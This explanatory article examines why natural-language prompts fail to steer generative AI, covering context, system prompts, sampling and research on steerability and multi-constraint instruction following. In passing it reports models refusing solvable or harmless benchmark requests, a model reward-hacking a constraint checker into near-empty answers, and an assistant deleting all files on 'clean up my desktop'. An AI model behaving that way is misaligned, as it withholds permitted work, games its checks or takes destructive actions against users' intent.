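# Why chat prompts fail to steer generative AI output: repeated instructions, ignored constraints and the limits of natural-language control

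## What happens when a user types an instruction to a generative system?

Generative AI systems produce text, pictures, slides, code and other material. People mostly direct them by typing a prompt, which is a description of the output they want, and they type again if the result is wrong. Most of these products are built on a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next.

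Prompting requires no manual, covers a huge range of tasks, and often works, but it can fail in ways that are strange to anyone used to ordinary software. Suppose a user has a 20-page report with some passages highlighted in yellow. She uploads it and types, "Make an eight-slide deck from this report. Feature the highlighted passages. No photographs." The system returns twelve slides. She points out that she asked for eight and gets another deck that is still wrong. A third request also fails to produce what she wanted. In this ordinary case, her request contained three constraints (requirements the output must meet), all short and in plain English.

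### What reaches the model

Software first cuts her text into tokens, which can be whole words, pieces of words or single characters. Anthropic's *Glossary* says that a token for Claude, the company's family of models, is about 3.5 characters of English. At that rate, her request is about 26 tokens long, and the report, at some 3,000 characters a page, is about 17,000 tokens.

Both go into the context, which is all the text the model has available when it writes a reply. According to Anthropic's developer documentation page *Context windows*, the context also includes the earlier messages from both sides, any images and files, descriptions of the tools the model can use, the product's own instructions, and the reply itself as it grows. Each message is a turn, and the reply from one turn becomes part of the input to the next. So by her third request, the model is working from the report, all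 three of her messages and two unwanted decks. Her corrections were added to the earlier material without replacing it, so the twelve-slide deck is still in the context.

Anthropic's recent models accept up to a million tokens, more than fifty times the length of her report, so space is not the problem here. It can become a problem in very long conversations, because a chat app may drop the oldest turns or replace them with a summary. Anthropic also warns that accuracy and recall get worse as the number of tokens grows.

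She never sees the product's own instructions. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company's apps open every conversation with a system prompt, which gives the model up-to-date information and encourages certain behaviours. In Anthropic's illustration of a session with its coding tool, Claude Code, the system prompt takes up about 4,200 tokens, some 160 times the length of her request. In *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted in April that Anthropic was the only major lab publishing the system prompts of its chat products. But Anthropic publishes just one version of the core text for current models, and chats with web search turned on use others.

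System prompts can greatly affect the output. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, quotes a passage telling the model to keep replies "focused, brief, and concise" and to give only a high-level summary unless the user asks for more. The same prompt forbids drawing known cartoon characters. When Willison tried the prompt's own example, a request for a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog, the model drew a skateboarding axolotl and said it had made a substitution. Moss, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Context*, describe a hypothetical engineer who repeatedly tries to draft an email for a scientific team while a hidden instruction specifies text at a school reading level.

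Model developers have rules for such conflicts. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a "chain of command" in which every instruction, whether from OpenAI, a product's developer or the user, carries a level of authority. When instructions conflict, the model should prioritise the one with higher authority. If nobody has stated a preference, the model uses a default. If the developer of a slide product has told the model to illustrate every slide, that instruction competes with the user's "no photographs", and the user cannot easily find out that it exists.

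### How the model writes the reply

The model produces the deck one token at a time. At each step it uses the whole context to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the context, and runs the model again.

A setting called temperature controls how far the draw favours the likeliest tokens. If the model gives token *i* the probability p_i, then at temperature T the software uses

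p_i^(1/T) / Σ_j p_j^(1/T)

Suppose that after the eighth slide the model assigns a 90% probability to the token that ends the deck and 10% to the one that starts a ninth slide. A temperature of 1 leaves those probabilities unchanged. At 0.5 the chance of a ninth slide falls to about 1%, and at 2 it rises to 25%. At zero the software takes the most likely token, though Anthropic warns that even then identical inputs may produce different outputs. If the model assigns a higher probability to starting the ninth slide than to ending the deck, lowering the temperature makes the error more likely.

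Nothing in this loop checks whether the deck has eight slides. The word "eight" only shifts probabilities, usually in the right direction if the model is good. Many current products also let the model reason before it answers, or run a small program that counts the slides, which can catch a wrong count. But unless the developers require that check, whether it happens depends on the same token-by-token process. Developers can also block tokens that would break a rule, a technique called constrained decoding, but typing a request into a chat box does not turn it on.

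The word "eight" influences the reply because of how the model was trained. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word of existing documents. According to Anthropic's glossary, models at this stage are "not inherently good at answering questions or following instructions". Such a model might well continue her request with a second request, since some documents are full of requests. Developers therefore train the model further. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank alternative replies, and the training makes replies like the higher-ranked ones more likely.

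Training makes a model more likely to follow an instruction but does not guarantee that it will. OpenAI gives several reasons why its models do not fully behave as it intends. One is that real use contains far more situations than any training process can cover. Another is that a model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons, then do something else in a new situation.

Many image models start from random noise and refine the whole picture over a series of steps, using a numerical encoding of the prompt to guide each step towards a picture that fits the description. (Others produce a picture token by token, much as a language model produces text.) A phrase such as "three chairs" therefore affects the picture as a whole, and the software has no separate list of objects to check. The same words produce a different picture when the starting noise is different. When a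 system starts afresh for each request, a user who asks for one small change may find that the rest of the picture has changed too.

### A number in a field and a number in a sentence

A print dialog works differently. When the user types 8 in the box for copies, the program stores the value and sends eight copies to the printer. If she types "about eight", she gets an error. The program has to use the number in the way the programmer specified, whereas a generative system uses the same number in a prompt as a clue about what text should follow.

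Hutchins, Hollan and Norman (1985), in *Direct Manipulation Interfaces*, drew a related contrast between interfaces built as conversations and interfaces built as little worlds. In a conversation, the user talks about things she cannot touch. In a little world, she acts on the things themselves: "Instead of describing the actions of interest, the user performs those actions." They still saw some use for language, because an interface fitted closely to one kind of task makes that task easy but may make everything else impossible. For example, a box that sets the number of slides cannot be used to make the third slide less gloomy.

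The same paper describes two gaps between people and machines whose names became standard through Norman's later writing. In *The Design of Everyday Things*, Norman (2013) describes the gulf of execution, where people try to figure out how a device operates, and the gulf of evaluation, where they try to figure out what happened. His example is his landlady's filing cabinet. The handle and catch made it obvious how to open the top drawer, until it stuck. She knew which papers she wanted but not what to do next, and Norman opened the drawer by banging on it.

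Language models narrow the gulf of execution because users have no commands to learn, but Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues (2023) argue in *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* that the models open another gulf. The gulf of envisioning is the distance between what a person has in mind at the start and a prompt that anticipates how the model could produce a good result. For example, someone types "Write a toast for Taylor" and gets an adequate toast, but they wanted five heartwarming minutes for a best friend's retirement party, with a humorous twist and a mention of golf. To ask for that, they would have had to think of it first. Subramonyam and colleagues divide the difficulty into not knowing what the task should be, how to instruct the model, and what to expect back. Users can reach the result they want by trial and error, but this takes time, and people tend to fixate on the first draft they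 see. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) still treats this gulf as a core design problem.

The gulf of envisioning is a theory based on cognitive science and a close look at a few interfaces, with no measurement of how often each difficulty arises. It fits "feature the highlighted passages" rather well, but it does not fit "eight", because the user clearly envisioned eight slides and said so. After the second bad deck, she is in the same position as the landlady, with a clear goal, the obvious action already tried, and no hint of what else might work. For requests like hers, it seems too generous to say that language models have narrowed the gulf of execution.

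### Four places where a request can fail

A bad deck does not show which part of the process went wrong. There are four candidates:

- The user did not say it. "Feature" might mean quoting a passage in full, summarising it, or giving it a slide of its own. The term for a request that leaves open something the user cares about is underspecification.
- The software did not pass it on. If the product extracts only plain text from the file, the yellow disappears and the model never receives it.
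- The model did not satisfy it. "Eight" was there in the context, and twelve slides came out.
- The model satisfied the words but not the intention. Eight slides come back, with twelve slides' worth of text on them in tiny type.

Better models can reduce the problem of unstated requirements, but probably not eliminate it. As OpenAI points out, a model can rely only on what it can observe in the interaction, which rarely includes the user's full situation or the purpose of the output. It has to infer the rest and will sometimes get it wrong.

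Users may underestimate how much the software between them and the model affects the output. Moss and colleagues interviewed 17 hardware and software engineers at a chip company who used its in-house chat tools. The most common problem, which 11 of them reported, was how the tools handled documents. The tools would take an answer from the table cell next to the right one, or from a footnote when the main text was more authoritative. The researchers counted only two complaints of "inability to follow instructions". The group was small and unusual, and a count of complaints doesn't measure how often the tools failed. The model may also have caused some of the document problems, since it can misread a table that arrived intact. Still, the findings are a reason to suspect the file handling before the wording of the prompt.

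In an example from OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files, following the words but missing the intention. OpenAI writes in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) that models need to understand human intentions and values and go beyond interpreting the specific instructions they receive. This should prevent some such mistakes, but a model that infers what the user needs could also decide that a 20-page report needs twelve slides, whatever the user asked for.

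These categories overlap. Moss and colleagues trace several problems, including hallucination and tone, to more than one part of the system. Failures involving hidden instructions are also hard to classify. If the product's hidden instructions call for pictures and the model follows them despite the user's "no photographs", the failure still counts as one where the model received the user's instruction and did not satisfy it, even though the cause lies in the product.

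Where the failure occurred determines what is worth trying next. A user who left out a requirement can add it in another message. If the software discarded a file's highlighting before the model received the file, asking again for "the highlighted passages" won't help, but pasting those passages into the chat might.

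## Does rewriting the prompt bring the result closer to what the user wants?

Rewording a prompt can fix a wrong result only if the model is able to produce what the user wants. If an image model can't draw a legible page of small print, no prompt will make it do so. If it can, the user still has to find wording that produces it. A model's steerability is how well users with a goal can find such wording.

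### Two ways to fall short

Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, separate the two problems with a little algebra. Let r be a function that scores every output by how well it would suit a particular user, and let h be the output she ends up with. Write r*(X) for the best score among all imaginable outputs, and r*(S) for the best score among the outputs the model can produce. Then her shortfall is

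r*(X) − r(h) = [r*(X) − r*(S)] + [r*(S) − r(h)]

The first bracket is the producibility gap and the second is the steerability gap. Suppose the perfect birthday banner would score 10, the best banner the model could make would score 9, and the one she has after an hour of prompting scores 5. Of the five points she is missing, one comes from the limits of what the model can draw, and four come from the difficulty of getting it to draw the best banner it can.

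A model can be easy to steer and still be unable to make the picture a user wants. A model that only ever made one picture, for example, would be perfectly steerable but almost useless. When Vafa and colleagues restricted a version of Stable Diffusion to a few random starting points, people could steer it more easily, but it could no longer produce as wide a range of pictures.

The steerability gap is hard to measure because researchers don't know what a user has in mind and can't search everything a model could produce for the best match. Vafa and colleagues avoid both problems by showing someone a picture the model has already made and asking them to reproduce it with the same model. The score is minus the distance between the user's picture and the goal, as judged by other people. The highest possible score is zero, and the model can reach it because it made the goal picture. The producibility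 gap is therefore zero, and any remaining distance is the steerability gap.

The task is harder than ordinary use because someone who wants a birthday banner would be happy with many different banners. It is also easier, because the participants could see exactly what they were aiming at and so never had to cross the gulf of envisioning that Subramonyam and colleagues describe.

### Five attempts to copy a picture

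In the March 2025 preprint of their paper, Vafa and colleagues report results for ten image models, including DALL-E 2 and 3 and several versions of Stable Diffusion and Flux. They generated 554 goal pictures from captions in a public dataset. Then 277 people tried to copy them. They had five attempts at each picture and could revise the prompt after each result. Other people judged the copies.

The judges said they would be unsatisfied with 60% of the copies. They would be very unsatisfied with 27% and very satisfied with 10%. The fifth attempt was closer to the goal than the first in 62% of cases. A result of 50% would mean that four rounds of rewording made no difference. The share of cases that improved ranged from 51% for one Stable Diffusion model to 74% for Photon-flash.

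The judges also chose whether each prompt better described the goal picture or the picture the model had made from that prompt. They chose the goal 54% of the time for first prompts and 62% for fifth prompts. A picture made from a prompt should fit it at least as well as the goal does, so these figures suggest that the models often missed things people had said, although the standard errors are large (six or seven points).

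The scores did not change significantly when Vafa and colleagues repeated the test on the eight models that let users fix the random noise each attempt starts from. Without that control, fresh noise on each attempt could make an exact copy impossible.

### Learning or luck?

Comparing first and fifth attempts slightly understates how well users do, because they can keep whichever picture was best. On an automatic measure of similarity, people's best attempts scored 23% higher on average than their first. But picking the best of five attempts would raise the score somewhat even if people learned nothing.

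To estimate how much of the improvement could come about this way, Vafa and colleagues took 100 sets of human attempts and asked GPT-4o, a language model, for more detailed variations of the first prompt in each. They did not show it the goal or any of the pictures. With as many rewrites as the people had made, GPT-4o achieved 52% of the human improvement. With twenty rewrites, it achieved 87%.

This is rather discouraging for the users, who had seen the goal and every failed attempt but gained less than twice as much as a program with access to neither. It also suggests that users could generate many variations of a prompt with little effort and pick the best picture. But in the test a program compared every picture with the goal and counted the closest one, so this strategy needs a user who can recognize the right picture.

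GPT-4o may have matched half of the users' improvement because it had instructions to add detail, which may help with image models no matter who adds it. The users could still have learned something real, so the experiment does not show that half of their improvement was luck. New random noise also contributes, because a user who submitted the same prompt five times and kept the best picture would see some improvement too. Comparing these results with results from unchanged prompts would help separate the effect of new wording from that of new noise.

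### The same test with headlines

Vafa and colleagues ran a smaller version with five language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A model rewrote a news headline in a particular style and tone. Participants saw both headlines and had five attempts to make the model turn the original into the rewritten version. Their prompts could include words from the original but not from the rewritten version.

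Across 118 goal headlines, judges were very satisfied with fewer than a fifth of the results. The last attempt was closer to the goal than the first 47% of the time, with a standard error of three points, so there was no sign that rewording helped. The study had to ban words in the goal headline from the prompts, since people would otherwise have typed the answer. But an ordinary user who wants a particular word in a headline can ask for it, so the headline study is weaker evidence about everyday prompting than the picture study.

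In the version published at the NeurIPS conference later in 2025, Vafa and colleagues still conclude that all the models perform poorly on steerability. They also report more than twice the improvement when people steer with pictures instead of text.

### How people reword their prompts

In *Why Johnny Can't Prompt* (2023), Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues watched people who were not AI experts design prompts for chatbots. The participants struggled to make systematic progress, according to Vafa and colleagues' summary of the study. *ArtWhisperer* (2023) collected people's repeated attempts to match a target image. Participants tended to change the prompt in small steps, and for most targets a step improved the picture only 40% to 60% of the time.

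*Position* (2026), a paper on natural and formal languages, describes a 2023 dataset of people's successive prompts to the image generator Midjourney. Over a session, the prompts became longer and grammatically more complex, and they shifted towards phrasing that the model responded to more reliably. A user might begin with "a cat" and end up specifying the breed, the pose, the camera angle and the lighting. These changes come partly from users stating what they wanted all along and partly from their learning which wording works with the model.

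One experiment randomly assigned people to DALL-E 2, the more capable DALL-E 3, or DALL-E 3 with a language model rewriting their prompts. People with DALL-E 3 got closer to their target images than those with DALL-E 2. To separate the effect of the better model from the effect of people adapting their prompts to it, the researchers also ran the prompts written for DALL-E 2 through DALL-E 3. According to the summary *As Generative Models Improve, People Adapt Their Prompts*, the model accounted for 51% of the gain and the adapted prompts for 48%. The whole gain was small, at about 0.016 on a similarity scale that goes up to 1.

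Automatic rewriting cut DALL-E 3's advantage over DALL-E 2 by nearly 58%, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's automatic prompt rewriting reduces DALL-E 3's performance, study finds*. Users would have done better if the software had passed on prompts written for the older model unchanged. A rewriter that doesn't know the user's goal has to guess, and each wrong guess takes the picture further from that goal.

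Rewriting can work very well when the prompt already contains everything needed. *GenOlympiad* (October 2026), a benchmark of hard tasks for image models, includes prompts that require the model to work something out before it can draw the answer. When GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the prompts for the image model GPT-Image-2.5, the strict score rose from 14.9 to 33.0. A rewriter called PromptEnhancer-32B made almost no difference with the same image model. The stronger language model probably did the reasoning and gave the image model a plainer description. Such rewriting should help much more when a request is complete but difficult than when it leaves out what the user cares about.

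Some users run out of ways to reword a prompt. In a study for *Varif.ai to Vary and Verify User-Driven Diversity in Scalable Image Generation* (2025), participants asked for pictures of diverse doctors, with one doctor in each picture, but got crowds of doctors. One participant complained, "I don't know why it keeps giving me so many [doctors]," and could not think how to make the request clearer. Several participants gave up early. Most people in the study were new to image models, but an expert might not have known what to type either.

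### Do newer image models respond better?

The newest of the ten image models in the study by Vafa and colleagues date from 2024. Current systems draw better and follow longer prompts. Many can also take the previous picture as an input, so a new prompt can correct it instead of starting over, which removes one of the handicaps in the original test. The closest experiments on recent systems each differ from that study in some important way.

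Hu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026), in *Why Human Guidance Matters in Collaborative Vibe Coding*, had people recreate pictures of animals by instructing GPT-5, which drew by writing code for shapes. In each round, the participant looked at the target and the last two drawings, picked the better one, and typed an instruction for improving it. Separate human raters judged similarity to the target, which rose by as much as 23.4% over 15 rounds. In the main experiment, successive participants worked on the same drawing, but drawings by people who worked alone also improved.

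When GPT-5 took over both choosing a version and writing the instruction, the drawings got worse over the rounds. Its instructions averaged 755 words, compared with 18 for humans. Capping its instructions at 10, 20 or 30 words did not help, so length was not the main problem. Hu and colleagues suggest that people were better at spotting what was wrong with the current drawing, while GPT-5 kept describing the target.

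So repeated prompting can work, though a 23% gain over 15 rounds is slow. It worked partly because people could reject a bad change. When Hu and colleagues removed the choice between versions and always carried the latest drawing forward, the final ratings fell from about 2.7 to 2.3. However, the experiment does not isolate steerability, because the targets were ordinary generated images that GPT-5 may not have been able to reproduce in code whatever the prompt.

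*The Image Reconstruction Game* (Hakimov, D'Agostini and colleagues, 2026) tested two image models, GPT-Image-1.5 and Gemini 3.1 Nano Banana, with language models in place of human users. A language model looked at a target image and issued corrections for up to ten turns. With GPT-5.2 giving the corrections, Nano Banana's pictures generally improved. GPT-Image-1.5's final picture was better than its first in 18% of cases and worse in 32%.

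How much rewording helped depended heavily on how detailed the messages were. When messages were limited to 10 tokens instead of 200, GPT-Image-1.5 improved on its first picture 64% of the time, because that first picture was so sparse. Longer messages still led to better final pictures. A user who gives a lot of detail at the start may therefore gain less from rewording but still end up with a better result. These percentages are rough, because they come from automated judges whose preferences agreed only weakly with people's.

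In small studies of recent image tools, text prompts worked better for some goals than others. In *OnomaCompass* (2026), participants designing textures found Nano Banana controllable when they could describe what they wanted, but finding the words was their main difficulty. In *Enhancing Generative AI Image Refinement with Scribbles and Annotations* (2026), people preferred typing for overall qualities such as lighting and materials, but needed repeated trial and error to change one part of a picture with text.

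An interviewee in *reComposer* (2026), a November study with eight participants, likewise says image models get "to 90% really quickly", but "dialing in that last 10% is so difficult". None of the eight used these models for finished images. Several also found that a chat tool filled in details they had not decided on, and they then became attached to the picture it gave them. None of these studies measured whether a fifth prompt gives a better result than the first, so it is unknown how much the 62% has changed since 2024.

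### Changing one thing and getting two

Rewording a prompt can also spoil a part of the result that was already right. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, measured this by asking language models to rewrite texts. They used fixed formulas to score each text from 0 to 1 on reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. The four scores place each text at a point in a four-dimensional space. A request specifies a move from the source text to a target point, and the steering error is the distance from the model's rewrite to that target.

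Chang and colleagues split this error into two parts. Miscalibration is how far the rewrite overshoots or undershoots in the requested direction, divided by the length of the requested move. Side effects are movement at right angles to the requested direction, divided by the length of the move the model made.

Suppose a teacher has a chatty story that scores 0.3 for difficulty and 0.2 for formality. She wants to raise the difficulty to 0.6 for an older class and keep it chatty. The model returns a version that scores 0.7 for difficulty and 0.5 for formality.

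- She asked for a move of 0.3 in difficulty and got 0.4, so the miscalibration is 0.1/0.3, or about 0.33.
- Formality rose by 0.3 although she wanted no change. The whole move was √(0.4² + 0.3²) = 0.5 long, so the side effect is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6.
- The steering error is √(0.1² + 0.3²), or about 0.32, and most of it comes from the formality she never asked for.

She could now ask for something less formal, but the model may well make the story easier again.

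The teacher's request is harder than it looks because it goes against a tendency seen in the results. When a prompt asked for harder text but didn't ask for any change in formality, Llama 3.3 70B tended to make the text more formal as well. Difficult writing is often formal, and the model seems to have linked the two. Its median steering error was 0.404 when a request moved difficulty and formality in the same direction and 0.535 when it moved them in opposite directions.

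Over the full set of 2,048 requests, larger models had less miscalibration but almost as many side effects. Llama 3.3 70B's median side effect was 0.718, so a typical rewrite changed the text about as much in ways the user hadn't requested as in the way they had. GPT-4.1's median steering error was 0.429, compared with 0.770 for random scores.

Better prompts helped only partly. On the small Llama 3.1 8B, prompts that specified what to change, but didn't warn the model to leave everything else alone, cut median miscalibration from 0.667 to 0.444. Side effects remained severe with every wording, including prompts that contained the warning.

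Sampling several rewrites and keeping the best one worked better. With four tries, the small model reached a steering error of 0.404, slightly lower than GPT-4.1's error with one. The small model could therefore produce better rewrites than it usually did, which is another example of the steerability gap. But each doubling of the number of tries lowered the error by at most 0.031, and a program chose the best rewrite by computing the four scores, whereas a person would have to read every version.

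Training helped more than either. Chang and colleagues trained the small model to reduce steering error on only difficulty and formality, and the mean error fell from 0.300 to 0.119. Picking the best of 128 rewrites from the untrained model reduced it only to 0.210. Training did not reduce side effects, but the comparison favors the untrained model because it returned the source text unchanged 13% of the time, which causes no side effects.

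These models are from 2025 or earlier, and the formulas are crude. The one for formality, for example, measures only the mix of parts of speech. Some users who ask for a harder text would also be happy with a more formal one, but the teacher would not, and neither would anyone who has spent three prompts getting the tone right and now wants to change only the length.

Image models make unrequested changes too, but a warning in the prompt can do more to prevent them. *Can Nano Banana 2 Replace Traditional Image Restoration Models?* (2026) tested 12 prompts on 35 images. Prompts that did not ask the model to stay faithful to the original produced an average of two unfaithful results each, such as invented flames or colour in a black-and-white picture. Prompts that did ask for this averaged 0.5. Restoration may be a favourable case because the task mostly consists of staying faithful to the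 original, whereas a language model that makes a story harder to read has to change the same words that make it chatty.

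## How often do models meet every constraint when a request contains several?

Suppose a user asks for a deck with eight slides, the highlighted passages and no photographs. If a model meets each constraint 95% of the time, and failing one doesn't change its chance of failing another, about 86% of its decks (0.95³) would meet all three. If the user adds five more constraints, such as British spelling and no bullet points, about 66% (0.95⁸) would meet all eight. At 99% per constraint, about 92% would.

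Researchers therefore report two figures. Take m outputs with k constraints each, and let s_ij be 1 if output i meets constraint j and 0 if it doesn't. Then

per-constraint pass rate = (1/mk) Σ_i Σ_j s_ij

all-constraints pass rate = (1/m) Σ_i Π_j s_ij

A deck that gets seven of its eight constraints right adds seven to the first sum and nothing to the second.

If a model meets each of eight constraints in 95% of decks, the share of decks that meet all eight can be anywhere from 60% to 95%. It is 95% if all the failures fall in the same decks, and 60% if no deck has more than one failure, because the failures are then spread over 40% of decks. Multiplying the eight rates gives 66%, which is near the bottom of that range, so it is a rather pessimistic estimate if a model's failures tend to occur in the same decks.

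### Near-perfect scores on short lists

In 2023, Zhou and colleagues made this kind of measurement easier with IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts. Each prompt has one to three constraints, drawn from 25 types that a program can check, such as "write more than 400 words". Models in 2026 score close to the maximum. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) reports 94.0% for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5, and 87.5% for MiniMax M2.5.

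Some of that success is specific to the test. Pyatkin and colleagues found that models had overfitted to the 25 types, and in 2025 they released IFBench, which has 58 new ones. Models also do worse when tasks are slightly reworded. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) describes a study that gave credit for an IFEval task only if the model also solved several close variants of it. Scores fell by 18.3% for GPT-5, the least affected model, and by 61.8% for the most affected.

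Training on such constraints can also raise the score while making the answers useless. In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on the training set released with IFBench. A program rewarded the model for meeting the constraints, whether or not it answered the question. Its IFBench score rose from 27% to 43%, but its median answer shrank from 114 words to 28.5 after 180 training steps and to 18 after 390. Some answers contained only the required words.

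### Up to twelve constraints at once

Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, raised the number of constraints per request from one to twelve. In her benchmark, Constraint Saturation Evaluation, models write short texts under constraints drawn from 36 types, excluding combinations that no text could satisfy. A request might be for an essay on renewable energy that has exactly three paragraphs, uses no word longer than eight letters, and includes "solar", "carbon" and "wind". Programs checked every constraint, for a total of 369,753 checks across 15 models.

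The per-constraint pass rate fell gradually and closely followed the formula

72.0% × 0.922^(k−1)

so each extra constraint cost about 8% of whatever rate was left. Vasileva fitted the formula on requests with up to eight constraints. It then predicted the rates for nine to twelve constraints with an average error of 0.2 percentage points.

The share of answers that met every constraint fell much faster than the share of individual constraints met. With eight constraints, the models met about 41% of the individual constraints but met all eight in only 5.7% of answers. With twelve, they met all of them in 1.4% of answers. GPT-5.5 was the best model by a wide margin, and the share of its answers that met every constraint first dropped below half at seven constraints. For 12 of the 15 models, that share first dropped below half at three or fewer.

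| Model | Pass rate with one constraint | Per-constraint pass rate with eight | Number of constraints at which fewer than half of answers meet all |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 80.2% | 7 |
| Claude 4.7 Opus | 78.9% | 66.3% | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 30.2% | 4 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 80.3% | 50.2% | 3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 80.8% | 12.1% | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.2% | 41.2% | 2 |

The starting rate of 72% is a poor guide to ordinary requests, because Vasileva tuned the constraints to be neither trivial nor hopeless, and some are puzzles that no office worker would set, such as sentences whose word counts read the same forwards and backwards. The speed at which the rates fall is more informative. She estimates that typical real requests contain two to six constraints, and over that range most of these models go from usually succeeding to usually failing.

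The test also put models that reason at length at a disadvantage. It limited most models to 4,096 tokens, and some used them up before finishing the answer. Claude 4.7 Opus moved from tenth place to second when Vasileva raised its limit to 16,384. A higher limit might have helped other models too.

A passing answer may still not satisfy the user. When a request called for a certain number of code blocks, 82% of the passing answers contained empty ones, which the checking program had counted like any others.

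### Why the result beats simple multiplication

If every model met each of the eight constraints 41% of the time, independently of the others, about 0.08% of answers (0.41⁸) would meet all eight. The measured rate is 5.7%, about 70 times higher.

Part of the reason is that the 41% is an average over very different models, and a few good ones produce most of the perfect answers. GPT-5.5 met 80.2% of constraints at this level, and 0.802⁸ is about 17%. DeepSeek V4 Pro met 12.1%, and 0.121⁸ is practically zero. Raising each model's rate to the eighth power and averaging the 15 results gives about 1.5%.

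Constraints differ just as widely in difficulty. Over the whole test, models avoided a forbidden word 90% of the time but seldom hit an exact character count. When a request happens to contain eight easy constraints, models have a fair chance of meeting them all, and these requests raise the average.

Some problems also make an answer fail all its constraints at once. When failures are concentrated in a few answers like this, more of the others are perfect than if the same failures were spread out. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro refused about half of the requests they failed, although those requests all had solutions. DeepSeek V4 Pro left out the markers around its final text in 27% of answers, so the programs that check constraints also read its reasoning, and those answers tended to fail every constraint.

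Otherwise, Vasileva found that whether a model failed one constraint was little help in predicting whether it would fail another. The average correlation between two constraints was +0.067, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means that they always fail together. She concludes that choosing constraints cleverly won't prevent the decline, and that only better reliability on each one will help. This seems right as a general rule, but multiplying the success rates for each constraint still underestimates how often some models meet them all. GPT-5.5 met 85.8% of constraints when there were six. If failures were independent, about 40% of its answers would meet all six, but more than half did.

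### Planning, correcting and trying again

Vasileva tried three remedies, each on three models. The first was an instruction to plan before writing. Pass rates fell just as fast with it as with an equally long prompt that did not ask for a plan.

The second was to show the model its own answer and ask it to check and revise it. This raised the share of answers meeting every constraint by 3.7 percentage points for GPT-5.5 and 11.5 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro, but Claude 4.7 Opus did not improve. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) reports similarly small gains for older open models. Llama 3.3 70B met 88% of constraints when there were two and 66% when there were ten. The largest improvement any model made from a correction step was 7 points with two constraints and 4 with ten.

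The third remedy was to generate five answers and count a success if any of them met everything. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, then N independent attempts succeed with probability

1 − (1 − p)^N

so a 20% chance per attempt should become 67% with five. The actual gains peaked at 22 to 24 points, where the formula predicted 51 to 54. The five answers almost always had different wording, yet they tended to fail on the same requests. A user who presses "regenerate" should therefore expect some improvement, but much less than the odds for a single attempt suggest. Correction and retries each let a model handle one or two more constraints before its all-constraints rate fell below half.

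### Format is harder than tone

In the tests so far, the user states all the constraints in one message. *COMPLEXIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) spreads them over conversations with four to ten user messages and scores only the final reply, which must meet them all. In half of the benchmark, each conversation has only one to three format constraints from IFBench. One might require a certain keyword to be the twelfth word, for example, and another might set a minimum and maximum length. Xu and colleagues kept a conversation only if a strong model had met every constraint in at least one of eight tries, so the tasks were possible.

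The best of 14 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, met every format constraint in 48.4% of conversations, and the average was 25.1%. The models met only 37.5% of individual constraints, and this rate stayed roughly flat as the number of constraints per conversation rose from one to three. But they met every constraint in 33.4% of conversations that had one, 20.5% of those that had two, and only 12.5% of those that had three.

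The length of the conversation and the age of a constraint made no detectable difference. Models met constraints from the opening message as often as those from the last. Forgetting was therefore not the main problem in conversations of this length, though this may not hold for much longer conversations or those in which the user changes her mind.

The other half of the benchmark has semantic instructions, such as keeping the persona of a tour guide or writing for a certain audience. Models met 90.6% of these. But conversations had an average of 6.8 such instructions, and models met all of them in 53.0% to 76.5% of conversations, depending on the model. When a conversation had 15 to 20, models met all of them 28.3% of the time on average. Kutomanov cites a similar figure from AdvancedIF, a set of expert-written conversations with up to 20 criteria each. GPT-5 met every criterion in 77.9%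 of those conversations.

Much of the gap between 90.6% and 37.5% is probably due to the number of acceptable answers, since there are many ways to sound like a tour guide but only one way to make "harbour" the twelfth word. The checking also differs. A program can't tell whether an answer sounds like a tour guide, so language models judged most of the semantic instructions, and such judges can be lenient. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) compared the two methods on the same kind of constraint, with ten in each request. According to Kutomanov's summary, the judge found that 65.7% of answers met all ten, and the program found 21.3%. In the study by Xu and colleagues, swapping one judge for another changed a model's score by about seven points but barely affected the ranking. The top score is also open to question because it belongs to Claude Opus 4.6, which wrote the semantic tasks and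 was used to filter out those that were too hard.

Letting models reason before they answer helped a good deal with format. The share of conversations in which Qwen3.5 27B met every constraint rose from 22.3% to 37.6%, while its average output grew from about 700 tokens to more than 5,000. Vasileva found that planning does nothing, but she tested an added instruction to plan, whereas Xu and colleagues switched on a mode that the developers had built into the model. The extra tokens also leave room to check a draft.

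### Five hundred keywords

The most striking evidence of progress comes from a much simpler kind of constraint. For the IFScale test in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) asked 20 models to write a business report that included between 10 and 500 exact words from a list. The two best models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, were nearly perfect until the list reached 150 words or more. With 500 words on the list, the best model included 68% of them. Most errors were omissions, and the rest were variants such as "accountable" for "accountability".

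Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions in one year* describes a rerun from May 2026. Newer models included all 500 words, so Arize built a longer list. GPT-5.5 stayed at about 99% up to 5,000 words, apart from one dip. DeepSeek V4 Pro began dropping words at around 750 and missed nearly half at 2,000. Claude Opus 4.7 also missed about half, but only at 5,000. It often refused to answer because some words on the list triggered a safety filter. On very long lists, Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used its whole output limit on reasoning and wrote no report.

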